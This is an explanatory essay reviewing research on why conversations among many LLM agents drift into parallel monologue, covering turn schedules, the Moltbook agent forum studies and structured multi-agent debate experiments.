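# Why conversations among many LLM agents drift into parallel monologue

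## How LLM agents hold a group conversation, and what counts as a response

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text it is given. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with its own instructions. It reads messages, then writes a message or takes an action such as a web search. Developers now often put several agents into one conversation. Some have the agents debate a question and criticise each other's reasoning, hoping for a better answer than one model gives alone. Others split a job between agents, with one writing and another reviewing. On open platforms, agents belonging to many people post and comment, roughly as people do on a forum.

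The messages in these conversations are usually fluent but often have little to do with one another. On one such platform, Moltbook, *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that only 5% of comments were in threaded conversation. In the extreme case, called parallel monologue, several speakers share a conversation and each produces text that would have been much the same without the others' messages. This is harder to diagnose than it sounds, because the software that carries the conversation determines what each agent could have replied to, and "response" can mean several different things.

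### How a program assembles one turn

A model does nothing between messages and, by default, retains nothing. When an agent's turn comes, ordinary code written by whoever set up the conversation assembles a block of text, called the context, sends it to the model and gets back a continuation. The context normally starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that give the agent its role, its goal and perhaps a format to write in. The transcript of earlier messages follows, with each message labeled by author. The program then adds the continuation to the transcript as a new message for whoever writes next.

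Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the API as stateless by default, which means the developer's program must send the full conversation history with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a while instead. The developer can also write earlier messages in the model's voice. So the program controls everything an agent can know about the conversation. If the program drops a message, the agent cannot answer it, and someone who later reads the complete log may think the agent ignored it.

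Chat models work with only two conversational roles, "user" and "assistant", so a conversation among four agents needs another way to identify speakers. According to an older page of Anthropic's reference, its models were trained on alternating turns between the two roles, and the system merges consecutive messages in the same role. A common workaround gives an agent's own past messages the assistant role, gives everyone else's the user role, and writes each speaker's name into the text. Without the names, messages from the other three agents would look as if they came from one user. Some toolkits store an author name with each message, but the name reaches the model only if the program also copies it into the context.

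In research on debate, at least, agents usually receive each other's words. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 72.2% of the designs, every agent could reach every other, and 86.1% passed messages on word for word. Nearly all (94.7%) confined agents to the current debate, typically by pasting the earlier arguments into the prompt. So when an agent in one of these debates fails to respond to the others, missing text is not the most likely reason, with one large exception that depends on timing.

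### Who writes next

The turn schedule is the rule that decides which agent writes next, so it also determines what that agent can have read before writing. Under a fixed order, agents write one after another, each with all earlier messages in its context. *When Order Matters* (2026) used this schedule for debates among three agents over four rounds. Only the first of the twelve messages in such a debate is independent of the others.

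Agents can also write all at once. Everyone in a round then works from the same transcript, which stops at the end of the previous round, so nobody can answer a point that a peer is making in the current one. The first round is always parallel monologue because there are no earlier messages to answer. In *Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of how agents communicate, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that agents on this schedule may reason from outdated contributions and produce overlapping or contradictory proposals. Some designs add a summariser, another model that condenses each round before the next one starts. This keeps the context short, but the agents can't respond to anything the summary leaves out.

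A selector picks the next speaker during the conversation. In Microsoft's Agent Framework toolkit, a central orchestrator does this by rotation, by a rule the developer writes, or by asking a model. It broadcasts each reply to all the other agents, so the chosen agent has the full history.

With free posting, nobody allocates turns. Each agent becomes active on its own schedule, fetches part of the platform's content, and then posts, comments or does nothing. What it reads depends on what its program fetches, so an agent that retrieves an opening post without the comments can write a top-level comment (one on the post itself) but has no basis for a nested reply to another commenter.

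Motger and colleagues found that agents write one at a time in 42.4% of debate designs, in an order that is fixed, random or chosen by a coordinator, and simultaneously in 47.0%. Another 8.0% alternate between the two.

### Addressing, uptake and revision

Suppose four agents called Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev take turns writing about whether a town should close its market street to cars on Saturdays. Ada writes that the shops would lose customers who arrive by car. Ben thanks Ada for a valuable perspective and writes that buses need a clear route through the centre. Cleo writes that traffic fumes harm children and that health should come first. Dev writes that the issue has many sides and that barriers cost money. Each message is sensible, but each could have been written almost unchanged without the other three.

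In a second version, Ada opens with the same message, but Ben asks Ada whether the lost customers include those who use the car park behind the shops, which would stay open. Cleo, whose instructions include the town's parking figures, tells Ben that the car park is half empty on Saturdays, so many of those customers could still come. Before the discussion, Dev had voted against the closure because the town would have to pay for temporary parking. Dev now writes, without naming anyone, that the spare spaces remove most of that cost, and votes for a trial.

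The second version shows three kinds of responsiveness. Addressing is directing a message at a particular earlier message or speaker, as Ben does with Ada. Uptake is using the content of an earlier message, by answering it, rebutting it or building on it. Revision is changing an answer or position after reading other agents' messages, as Dev does with a new vote.

An agent can do any one of them alone. Ben's thanks in the first version address Ada and take up nothing Ada wrote. Dev could have used the parking figures without naming Cleo and still voted no, which would be uptake with neither addressing nor revision. And an agent might read three votes in favour, switch its own vote, and give a reason that nobody had mentioned, so that its message names no one and uses no one's argument. (Even the switch may have nothing to do with the other votes. The same model, asked the same question twice,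 sometimes gives two answers.)

The distinction matters because studies measure different kinds of response, sometimes under the same name. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three fairly small open models forecast how twenty news events would affect US inflation, over two rounds and with five random seeds for each event. The study counts a "peer reference" whenever a message contains another agent's name and the word "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support". It calls this explicit uptake, but the count measures addressing. It would include "I agree with Ada" regardless of what followed, but would miss Dev's use of the parking figures.

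On that measure, agents that could read only the current round named a peer in 32.0% of turns, against 28.2% for agents that could read only the previous round. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.069), and it partly reflects how often agents had a peer's message to read. With three agents and two rounds, a peer's message is available in four of the six turns under the current-round rule and in three under the previous-round rule. If the rates cover all six turns, agents named a peer in about 48% of the turns where a peer's message was available under the current-round rule and about 56% under the previous-round rule, which reverses the order. Comparisons between schedules need to adjust for this availability before they can show much about how agents respond.

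### How people tie a turn to a reply

People also have to settle who speaks next, and the way they do it makes replies hard to avoid. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) derives a short set of rules from recordings of everyday talk. The rules apply at each point where the current turn could be complete. If the speaker has picked someone, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next. If not, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may carry on.

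Speakers mostly choose who speaks next by starting an "adjacency pair", two turns in which the first calls for a certain kind of second. A question calls for an answer, and an invitation calls for an acceptance or a refusal. Addressing someone, even by name, is not enough to select them as the next speaker. An answer is addressed to the questioner, for example, but the questioner doesn't have to speak next. The pairing also makes a missing reply noticeable, because people attribute silence after a question to the person who was supposed to answer.

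Sacks and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to listen besides interest or politeness. Anyone who wants to speak, or might have to, must follow each utterance to find out whether their turn has come. Each reply also shows how its speaker understood the previous turn, so the previous speaker can correct a misunderstanding at once.

The four schedules for agents lack most of this. In a fixed order, Ben gets his turn regardless of what Ada wrote. A selector comes closer because it chooses the next speaker, but it need not ask that speaker a question. In one of Microsoft's examples, the orchestrator's instructions are to start with a researcher and then have a writer put together the final answer. Human debates also have turns fixed in advance, and Sacks and colleagues place them, with their longer turns, at the opposite end of a scale from conversation. But a debate's format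 also sets the purpose of many turns, such as rebuttal, while a fixed order among agents can leave the purpose open.

Designers can restore the pairing between a turn and its reply. *HEDGE* (2026) describes debates among three to six agents, who speak in a fixed order for at most 15 rounds and choose among moves such as PROPOSE, QUESTION and REFUTE. A REFUTE halts the main debate and opens a side dialogue, which runs until the agents reach a consistent interpretation or state an explicit resolution. Agents must reply to a REFUTE because the program will not resume the main debate without a reply.

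Models have some grasp of human turn-taking as observers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) found that they were better than people at predicting the next speaker in recorded meetings, but worse at identifying who was being addressed. Earlier work reviewed in *When2Speak* (2026) found that models need explicit training to decide when to speak.

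### Dialogue among five people, serial monologue among ten

Human groups do not always talk in tightly linked pairs either, and size seems to matter a good deal. In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000) randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read a one-page case of student plagiarism and ranked 13 issues by importance. Each group then discussed the case for about 20 minutes as if it were a university committee. Afterwards, each member ranked the issues again, this time based on what the group had said and agreed.

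The researchers compared each member's second ranking with the rankings of the people who had most often spoken directly before or after that member, and with the ranking of the dominant speaker, who had said the most. They corrected for how far the members had agreed beforehand. In groups of five, members ended up closest to the people with whom they had traded turns, and the dominant speaker had no special influence. In groups of ten, members moved towards the dominant speaker, and trading turns with someone made no detectable difference.

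The transcripts show the same pattern, but less strongly. In groups of five, 42.2% of three-turn sequences returned to the first speaker (A, then B, then A again), compared with 29.4% in groups of ten. The rates expected by chance were 17% and 12%. Both groups were therefore at about two and a half times the chance rate, so speakers in the larger groups still often talked in pairs. Speakers in the small groups interrupted 31% of turns, compared with 25% in the large ones, and their turns were shorter (16.8 words against 22.0).

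One possible reason is that people in small groups only attend to the exchanges they take part in. Fay and colleagues preferred the explanation that speakers design what they say for their audience, which is the current partner in a group of five and the whole group in a group of ten. To test this, they played the recordings to 100 people who had not been there. These listeners agreed more with each other about what mattered in the large-group discussions, and followed the dominant speaker only in those. This fits the audience explanation well, since the listeners had no conversation partner to attend to. The study used only one task and two group sizes, so it doesn't show where between five and ten the change happens.

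Serial monologue in this sense differs from parallel monologue, in which nobody's messages depend on anybody else's. The members of the ten-person groups were listening, and their view of the meeting shifted towards what one speaker had said. This result therefore doesn't show that large groups of agents will drift into parallel monologue.

The human explanation also depends on conditions that agents do not share. Carletta, Anderson and Garrod (2002), in *Seeing eye to eye*, argue that people understand each other by monitoring each other closely, so that a listener can step in as soon as something goes wrong, and that this becomes difficult as a group grows. An agent in a typical text debate receives a finished message, so it cannot follow the speaker's gaze or interrupt. It receives remarks meant for others in the same form as remarks meant for it, which makes taking part harder to distinguish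 from overhearing. When ten agents speak in a fixed order, each gets the same number of turns, so none can dominate by speaking most often, although Motger and colleagues note that early contributions can anchor later ones.

Adding agents enlarges the audience and also lengthens the transcript. If ten agents responded to each other less than five do, the cause might be a habit of writing for a crowd, which models could well have picked up from human text, or it might be the amount of text in the context. To tell which, an experiment would have to vary the number of agents while keeping the transcript the same length.

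## Agents on an open platform: the Moltbook studies

Moltbook lacks the controls of such an experiment but has many more agents. It opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post, comment and vote in topic communities. People are only supposed to watch, but Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, cautions that Moltbook doesn't verify this, so some of the "agents" may be people or may be following a person's orders.

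### Who runs the agents

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joins. The owner installs a "skill", a text file of instructions from Moltbook, and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. The skill has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of recurring jobs that OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. Free posting happens during these runs, when the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it: check the feed, maybe comment, maybe write a post.

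Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts behind the agents, almost all of them with exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion seems too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of these had neither a bio nor a picture of their own. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) looked for shared naming patterns, matching activity times and duplicate text, and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, 136 agent names posted an identical message 2,411 times. The timing of activity also reflects the owners' habits. Agents can post at any hour, but activity peaked during North American and European business hours.

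By Ayan's count, new posts peaked at 371,221 on 9 February and soon fell to the low tens of thousands a day. The platform carried on, and Meta was among the investors who took an interest. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, last revised in October) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Ayan had already counted 175,036 agents by the end of March, so the amount of text has apparently grown much faster than the number of agents writing it, although the two counts come from different datasets.

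De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook has many of the statistical regularities of human communities, such as a small minority of members producing most of the activity. Holtz (2026) also found some of these regularities, but warns in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that networks without any social exchange can have them too. The studies that look more closely at individual messages include no data from after March 2026, so they describe the models and instructions of early 2026.

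### How far a comment depends on its post

*Interaction Theater* merges three public snapshots of Moltbook's first three weeks, with 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments from 22,651 agents. The researchers could see only what the agents wrote, not their system prompts or models. They therefore asked whether a comment would fit equally well under some other post, which comes close to the definition of parallel monologue. Their main measure, specificity, uses only content words, meaning what remains after removing words like "the" and "when":

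overlap = content words that appear in both texts ÷ content words that appear in either

specificity = overlap with the actual post − mean overlap with ten random posts

For example, a post might read "Agents lose memory when the session ends. Write notes to a file." It has eight content words. One agent comments, "Notes help only if the agent reads the file later," which has six (notes, help, agent, reads, file, later). The two texts share "notes" and "file" and have 12 different content words in total, so the overlap is 2/12, or 0.167. If one of the ten random posts shares only "file" with the comment and the other nine share nothing, the mean random overlap is about 0.008, and specificity is 0.167 − 0.008 = 0.159.

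Another agent comments, "Great insight, fellow agents!" One of the comment's four content words, "agents", also appears in the post, so the overlap is 1/11, or 0.091. But "agents" is common on Moltbook. If nine of the ten random posts contain it and are as long as the real one, the mean random overlap is 0.082 and specificity drops to 0.009. Subtracting the random overlap removes nearly all the credit for a word that appears in most posts.

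In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, and 56% shared no content words. But this measure misses relevant replies that use different words. "Save your context to disk before shutdown" would score zero or less under the example post, although it responds directly to the post's point. To catch such cases, the researchers also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Of the comments with no shared words, 29% were meaningfully closer to their own post than to random ones. These make up about 16% of the whole sample, and subtracting them from the 65% would still leave around half of all comments with no detectable tie to their post.

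Ayan ran a similar comparison and took the result as proof that agents read what they respond to. The mean similarity between comment and post was 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones. *Interaction Theater* also found more overlap with the real post on average, so the two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their data. A minority of relevant comments is enough to raise an average. A comment can also be relevant without showing uptake. In the first version of the market-street conversation, Ben's remark about bus routes was on topic but used nothing Ada had written.

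*Interaction Theater* also measured how much each comment adds to the ones before it. Across 20,000 posts with at least five comments, 82% of the words in the second comment were new to the thread. This share fell to 45% by the tenth comment, 32% by the fifteenth and 10% by the thirtieth. *Interaction Theater* interprets the decline as agents repeating each other, but this measure is harder to interpret than specificity. Some decline is inevitable because more words have already been used, and an agent answering an earlier comment would also reuse words from it. The figures for later comments also come only from busy threads, which are unusual. Ayan found that 0.16% of posts held 52.8% of all comments, most of them short, formulaic replies from a few bots.

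The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 2,000 comments into six categories. It labelled 28.0% spam, 22.2% off-topic, 16.7% self-promotion and 13.2% substantive, with the rest generic praise or on-topic. Comments with zero or negative specificity made up three quarters of the sample but about 65% of all comments, so these shares don't describe Moltbook as a whole. The distortion is probably modest. If the high-specificity quarter is typical of all comments with positive specificity, reweighting the sample to match all comments would put spam between 23% and 29% and substantive comments at about 17%.

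The judge's reliability is a bigger worry. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, sorted 200 of the same comments and agreed with the first judge on 66.5% of them. This gives a kappa of 0.557, which researchers usually call moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both judges come from Anthropic, and the study doesn't compare their labels with human ones.

### Depth, reciprocity and speed

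The most consistent finding is that threads are flat. Top-level comments make up 95.0% of all comments in *Interaction Theater*, 94.7% in Dube, Zhu and colleagues' *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), 93.4% in Ayan's data and 88.8% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads no comment ever got a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post.

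Missing data could exaggerate this, because Moltbook's API makes it hard to retrieve long or deep threads in full. Ayan's collection has about 79% of all comments, and the missing ones may well include a disproportionate number of nested replies. But even if every missing comment were a nested reply, about 74% of all comments would still be top-level.

Estimates of reciprocity, meaning how often an agent that comments on another gets a comment back, vary much more. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) add two estimates from Moltbook's first days, and the highest estimate is nearly 20 times the lowest.

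| Study | Data up to | Reciprocity | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 19.7% | Links between agents, any thread |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | 12.9% | Links between agents, English posts |
| Eziz | 4 February | 1.0% | Pairs of agents, within one thread |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 4.1% | 148,273 unique pairs |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 3.3% | Links between agents, any thread |
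| Ayan | 29 March | 2.7% | Links from comments on posts only |

Much of the spread in reciprocity rates comes from how the studies define a mutual exchange. A link runs in one direction, from the commenter to the agent receiving the comment, so two agents who answer each other have two links but form one pair. Holtz's data contain 70,145 links among 63,246 pairs, so 6,899 pairs were mutual. These make up 10.9% of pairs but contain 19.7% of links. Eziz counts a pair as mutual only if both replies occur in the same thread, which is much stricter. Ayan leaves out replies to comments, so two agents who argued at length under a third agent's post would not count.

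The number of agents also affects reciprocity. Holtz's study covered 6,159 active agents over 3.5 days, while Zerhoudi and colleagues' covered more than 120,000 over 40 days, and with more agents, each is less likely to come across the same author twice. However it is defined, reciprocity measures only whether agents address each other, so two agents that each write "Great insight!" under the other's post count as fully reciprocal.

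The replies that do come are very fast. Eziz followed 223,316 comments from the first week. Only 9.6% got a direct reply, but half of those replies arrived within 4.55 seconds and 98% within five minutes, so a comment still unanswered after five minutes would almost certainly never get a reply.

In most of the studies, posts also tended to get their first comment quickly. The median wait was 16 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' study, 24 seconds in Holtz's and 55 seconds in Zerhoudi and colleagues', but 18.5 minutes in Ayan's. Ayan's data cover all of Zerhoudi and colleagues' period as well as later weeks, so the later weeks alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap may come from which posts each study counted.

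A language model can read a post and answer it within seconds, as Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument that a median reply time of 55 seconds is too short for reading and composing a reply may apply to people, but it does not apply to language models. Reply speed is better evidence of how agents are scheduled. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes will rarely find a comment that is five seconds old, so many of the fastest replies probably come from programs that watch the platform continuously.

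The evidence so far concerns addressing and, at best, uptake. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to measuring revision by following what agents post over time. It found that agents adapted very little to those they had interacted with.

### Why nested replies look different

The 5% of comments that answer another comment are the most informative for explaining parallel monologue, because they are more closely related to what they answer than top-level comments are to their posts. In *Interaction Theater*, nested replies had a mean overlap of 0.095 with the comment they answered, compared with 0.024 between top-level comments and their posts. Only 27% of nested replies shared no content words with their parent, against 56% of top-level comments. Dube and colleagues found the same contrast using embeddings, with a mean similarity of 0.230 between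 top-level comments and their posts, and 0.477 between replies to those comments and the comment above. If the reply format causes this difference, agents can respond to each other quite well, and the open question is why they so rarely use the format.

Part of the fourfold gap in overlap comes from length. Posts average 142 tokens and comments 63 in Dube and colleagues' data without spam and filler, and overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two texts. If a comment with 12 content words shares three with a post that has 60, the overlap is 3/69, or 0.043. If it shares three with another 12-word comment, the overlap is 3/21, or 0.143, which is more than three times as high. But length can't explain why top-level comments were twice as likely to share no words with the text they replied to, because a long post offers more chances to share at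 least one. So at least some of the difference is real.

It is less clear whether the nested format causes this. *Interaction Theater* suggests that models trained for turn-by-turn dialogue do better when they have a partner and a specific message to answer, but a top-level comment also answers a specific message, the post. The study acknowledges that agents that write nested replies may simply be different, perhaps more sophisticated, and Eziz's data are consistent with a selection effect. In communities for social chat, 11.0% of comments got a reply, with a median delay of 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.7% and 104 seconds in technical communities. A limited set of fast programs seems to write a large share of the nested replies. Some of those replies may also resemble their parent because the same agent wrote both, since Zhang and colleagues found that 8.0% of replies were agents answering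 themselves.

Selection can also work on whole threads. Dube and colleagues found that similarity to the original post rises with depth, from 0.230 for top-level comments to 0.288 and then 0.335 at the next two levels. They attribute this to survivorship, since threads that stay on topic are the ones that continue. Similarity to the immediate parent falls from 0.477 to 0.433, which one would not expect if each exchange drew the agents further into conversation.

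The nested replies show that some agents on Moltbook respond to specific messages, but they don't show that the other agents would do so if they used the reply function. Comparing nested and top-level comments by the same agent could change my reading of these results. The public data allow that comparison, but *Interaction Theater* doesn't report it. An experiment would be better still. It would give identical agents the same thread and randomly assign half of them to answer a particular comment and the other half to comment on the post.

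### Spam, operators and missing baselines

Many posts on Moltbook were never meant as conversation. Ayan found that 62.8% were token operations, mostly short lines of code that claim units of a cryptocurrency. Only 8.2% of these token posts received any comments, which explains why most posts on the platform get none. The token posts do much less to explain the shallow threads, because 83.7% of comments were on other posts. Ayan argues that separating out the token posts substantially weakens the earlier findings of shallow threads and low reciprocity, but reciprocity among the remaining posts was still only 2.7%.

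Spam in the comments is a more serious objection. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. In Dube and colleagues' data, 1% of agents produced 76% of posts and comments, so an average over comments mostly describes a few very active agents. *Interaction Theater* found that 67.5% of agents with at least ten comments varied their text a great deal from post to post, but this is a share of agents, whereas its 65% figure for unspecific comments is a share of comments. The latter figure might be lower if each agent had equal weight.

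The finding that threads are flat seems less vulnerable to this objection. When Eziz used only one comment from each thread, so that busy threads could not dominate, the share of comments with a reply fell from 9.6% to 7.2%.

Human instructions are harder to rule out as a cause, because none of the platform-wide datasets includes the agents' system prompts. An owner who wants followers or token sales may tell an agent to promote something under every post. Dube and colleagues inspected one representative OpenClaw agent and found about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes in its context before any post. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of what the model received. Moltbook's own checklist also matters, as some behaviour shifted when the platform changed it.

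Activation schedules could produce flat threads even among agents that respond well. An agent that wakes up, reads the newest posts and goes dormant again will miss most replies to its own comments. Eziz looked for the four-hour cycle that early observers had described and found almost no sign of it, measuring 0.03 on a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the cycle) to 1 (all activity at the same point in the cycle). That rules out agents waking together, but agents that each woke every four hours at different times would give much the same result.

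The models may also have been weak. Only 1.5% of agents name their model in their bio (mostly Claude), so we can't tell from these data whether better models wrote more responsive comments. That question matters more now than in February because the available models have improved a good deal.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of this literature. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% reciprocity with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but the 22% is the share of Twitter follower relationships that are mutual, not a rate of replies. Their classifier, trained on human debates and social media, labeled 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative relation to their posts and 0.01% as conflicting with them. A question or a thank-you can be a good response without being an argument, and without results from the same classifier on human threads, it is hard to say how these figures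 compare with human conversation.

Eziz provides the best baseline, with 9,878 comments from six Reddit communities over five days, measured in the same way. On Reddit, 36.2% of comments got a reply, compared with 9.6% on Moltbook. Five of the six communities are about programming, data or machine learning, and the sixth is about AI, so the closer match is Moltbook's technical communities, where the reply rate was 1.7%. The Reddit sample is small and lost 1,570 comments to missing identifiers, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. *Interaction Theater* has no such comparison for specificity. Reddit has plenty of short comments that would fit under any post, and a human figure to compare with the 65% would be easy to get, since the formula needs only posts and comments.

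## Agents in structured debates: what their replies contain and change

In research debates, there is much less uncertainty than on Moltbook about what the agents have read and been told to do. The researchers choose the models and write the instructions, the program passes each agent's messages to the others, and all the agents work on the same question. If the agents still don't respond to each other's points, the cause is probably the models, the instructions or the format.

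### The standard protocol

In the most common kind of debate, several agents first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the others' latest answers and reasons, and then answers again. The debate ends when the agents agree or reach a round limit, and a vote or a moderator settles any remaining disagreement. Motger and colleagues count an exchange as a debate only if agents can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds, which rules out one agent simply reviewing another's work. (A separate line of research has agents argue opposite sides before a judge.)

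Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used this protocol with up to five rounds for most tasks. Each agent gave an answer, its reasoning and a confidence score from 0 to 100. From the second round on, the prompt told each agent to evaluate whether the others had stronger evidence or reasoning, and to say whether it was keeping or changing its answer.

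An agent can still follow such instructions in form only, by writing that it has considered the other answers and then repeating its own reasons. The group's final answer won't reveal this, because a simple vote on the agents' first answers might well have produced the same result. Researchers have to read the messages and track each agent's answers through the debate to find out what effect the exchange had.

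### Reported agreement and actual answers

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, checked what agents said about their agreement against what happened to their answers. The debates covered 50 opinion questions from international surveys, each with fixed options and no correct answer. A team consisted of three copies of one model (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra), three models from the GPT-5.6 family, or three models from different developers (Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling). The agents debated in pairs for four turns or in threes for five.

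The format required an agent to reply to one particular message on each turn. The agent also recorded how far it agreed with that message and which survey option it now chose, and wrote a paragraph stating its position. The other agents received only the reply. On friendly turns, agents were told to seek common ground and concede good points. On hostile turns, they were told to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. Neutral turns had no extra instruction.

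Tone greatly affected reported agreement, the first of the study's five layers. Agents reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly turns, depending on the team, and in 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. Neutral turns were close to friendly ones, at 64.7–92.4%. Only nine of 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree". Under hostile instructions, copies of the same model mostly moved to "leaning agree". Agents in mixed teams chose "leaning disagree" much more often than the copies did. In pairs, they chose it in 43.7% of hostile turns, compared with 12.0% for the copies.

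The second layer checked these labels against the text. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from outside the debating teams, rated a sample of replies without seeing the label or the tone instruction, and its rating matched the agent's 81.8–92.2% of the time. The hostile instruction therefore changed what agents wrote as well as how they labelled it. But Gemini rated 19.1–27.7% of the replies that agents had labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement, so some of the reservations that agents reported barely showed in their messages.

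The agents' answers changed much less. In pairs, an agent switched options in 4.1–5.2% of turns (the third layer). An agent's option in its last turn was the same as at the start of the debate in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons (the fifth layer).

Two agents that choose the same option at the start have little reason to switch, so an unchanged option doesn't mean the debate was empty. One debate asked whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the idea from the start. Terra, instructed to be hostile, challenged two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and revised its reasoning, but the exchange counts as "unchanged" because Inkling kept its option.

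Turns that follow a challenge are a better test of whether agents revise their positions. Qian breaks down the sampled turns in pairs by the label on the peer's previous reply. The table shows totals for those results, using counts calculated from the published percentages. A turn counts as a change if the judge found a different main conclusion in the agent's position text.

| Team | Changed after a peer agreed | Changed after a peer leaned towards disagreement |
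|---|---|---|
| Same model | 3 of 590 (0.5%) | 17 of 77 (22%) |
| Same family | 4 of 531 (0.8%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Mixed | 4 of 488 (0.8%) | 19 of 176 (11%) |

Agents changed their conclusion about 20 times as often after a challenge as after agreement. Most of these changes came with an explicit concession. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's challenge, it switched options every time in the same-model and same-family teams and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. When it still leaned towards disagreement, it switched at most 3.1% of the time. So agents that reported strong agreement with a challenge usually weren't just being polite. The higher rate of change after challenges doesn't show that the challenges caused the changes, though, because peers may have objected more often to answers that were already shaky.

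### What the token probabilities add

An agent can become less sure of an option without abandoning it. To test for this, Qian used the two models whose output probabilities were available, Qwen and Inkling. Before each turn, Qian showed the model the discussion so far in a separate request, with reasoning switched off, and asked for a single letter naming its preferred option. The probability of the option the model had last chosen rose slightly over a turn, from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. Even after a challenge, it changed little, rising 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and falling 1.3 for Inkling.

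This measure probably understates the effect of argument. Qwen assigned the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question, and 93.0% once its own answer was in the context. A model that has to name a letter without reasoning may largely repeat its own answer from the context, whatever the peer has just argued.

A second test is more informative because it changes only the peer's message. The model rated its own earlier position text from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), once after the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length. When the peer had leaned towards disagreement and the agent then did the same, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. After a peer's strong agreement, the two ratings were almost identical. Inkling's ratings hardly changed in either case, with 6.97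 after filler and 6.84 after a challenge.

In a pure parallel monologue, replacing a peer's message with filler would have no effect. It had a clear effect for Qwen, although the test measured a rating rather than the next message. The two models also differed, which suggests that results for one team may not carry over to another.

Qian then tried to produce more revision by forcing disagreement. In 300 cases with mixed pairs, Qian privately instructed one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent leaned towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates. But it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The judge found a changed conclusion in 6.7% of the forced cases, less than the 11% after ordinary challenges in the table. This may be because objections that an agent raises unprompted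 are better, or because they are aimed at weaker answers.

The study can't show whether debate improves answers, because its questions have no correct option. It treats the probabilities as responses to a particular context rather than as lasting beliefs. An agent that finds an argument weak and keeps its view has still responded well. Qian suggests that agents rarely revise their views because they all have the same information, and recommends giving them different information or tools, but leaves testing this to later work.

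### Whether later turns add new arguments

Another way to examine a debate is to check whether each turn adds anything new. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) ran 426 debates on 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, with each motion debated in six languages. Each debate had eight turns of four or five sentences and four agents, two on each side, running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The agents received the full history and an instruction to respond to the previous speaker.

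Another model extracted up to four arguments from each turn, and Lai compared embeddings of their main claims. The measure was cosine similarity, which is higher when two claims have closer meanings and reaches 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction:

similarity of an argument = its highest cosine similarity to any argument from an earlier turn

score of a turn = the mean of these values over all arguments in the turn

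Suppose earlier turns in the market-street debate contain two arguments, one that shops would lose customers who drive and one that buses need a clear route. A new turn also contains two arguments. The first, that shops depend on people who come by car, has a similarity of 0.80 to the argument about customers and 0.30 to the one about buses, so it gets the higher of the two, 0.80. The second, that traffic fumes harm children, has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, so it gets 0.45. The turn's score is the average, (0.80 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.625.

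English debates averaged 0.662 with the main embedding model. Different claims about the same motion are bound to be fairly similar, so this score doesn't mean that agents repeated two thirds of their arguments. The score also tends to rise as a debate goes on, because each new argument has more earlier ones to match. This makes it more useful for comparing debates than for measuring repetition in any single one.

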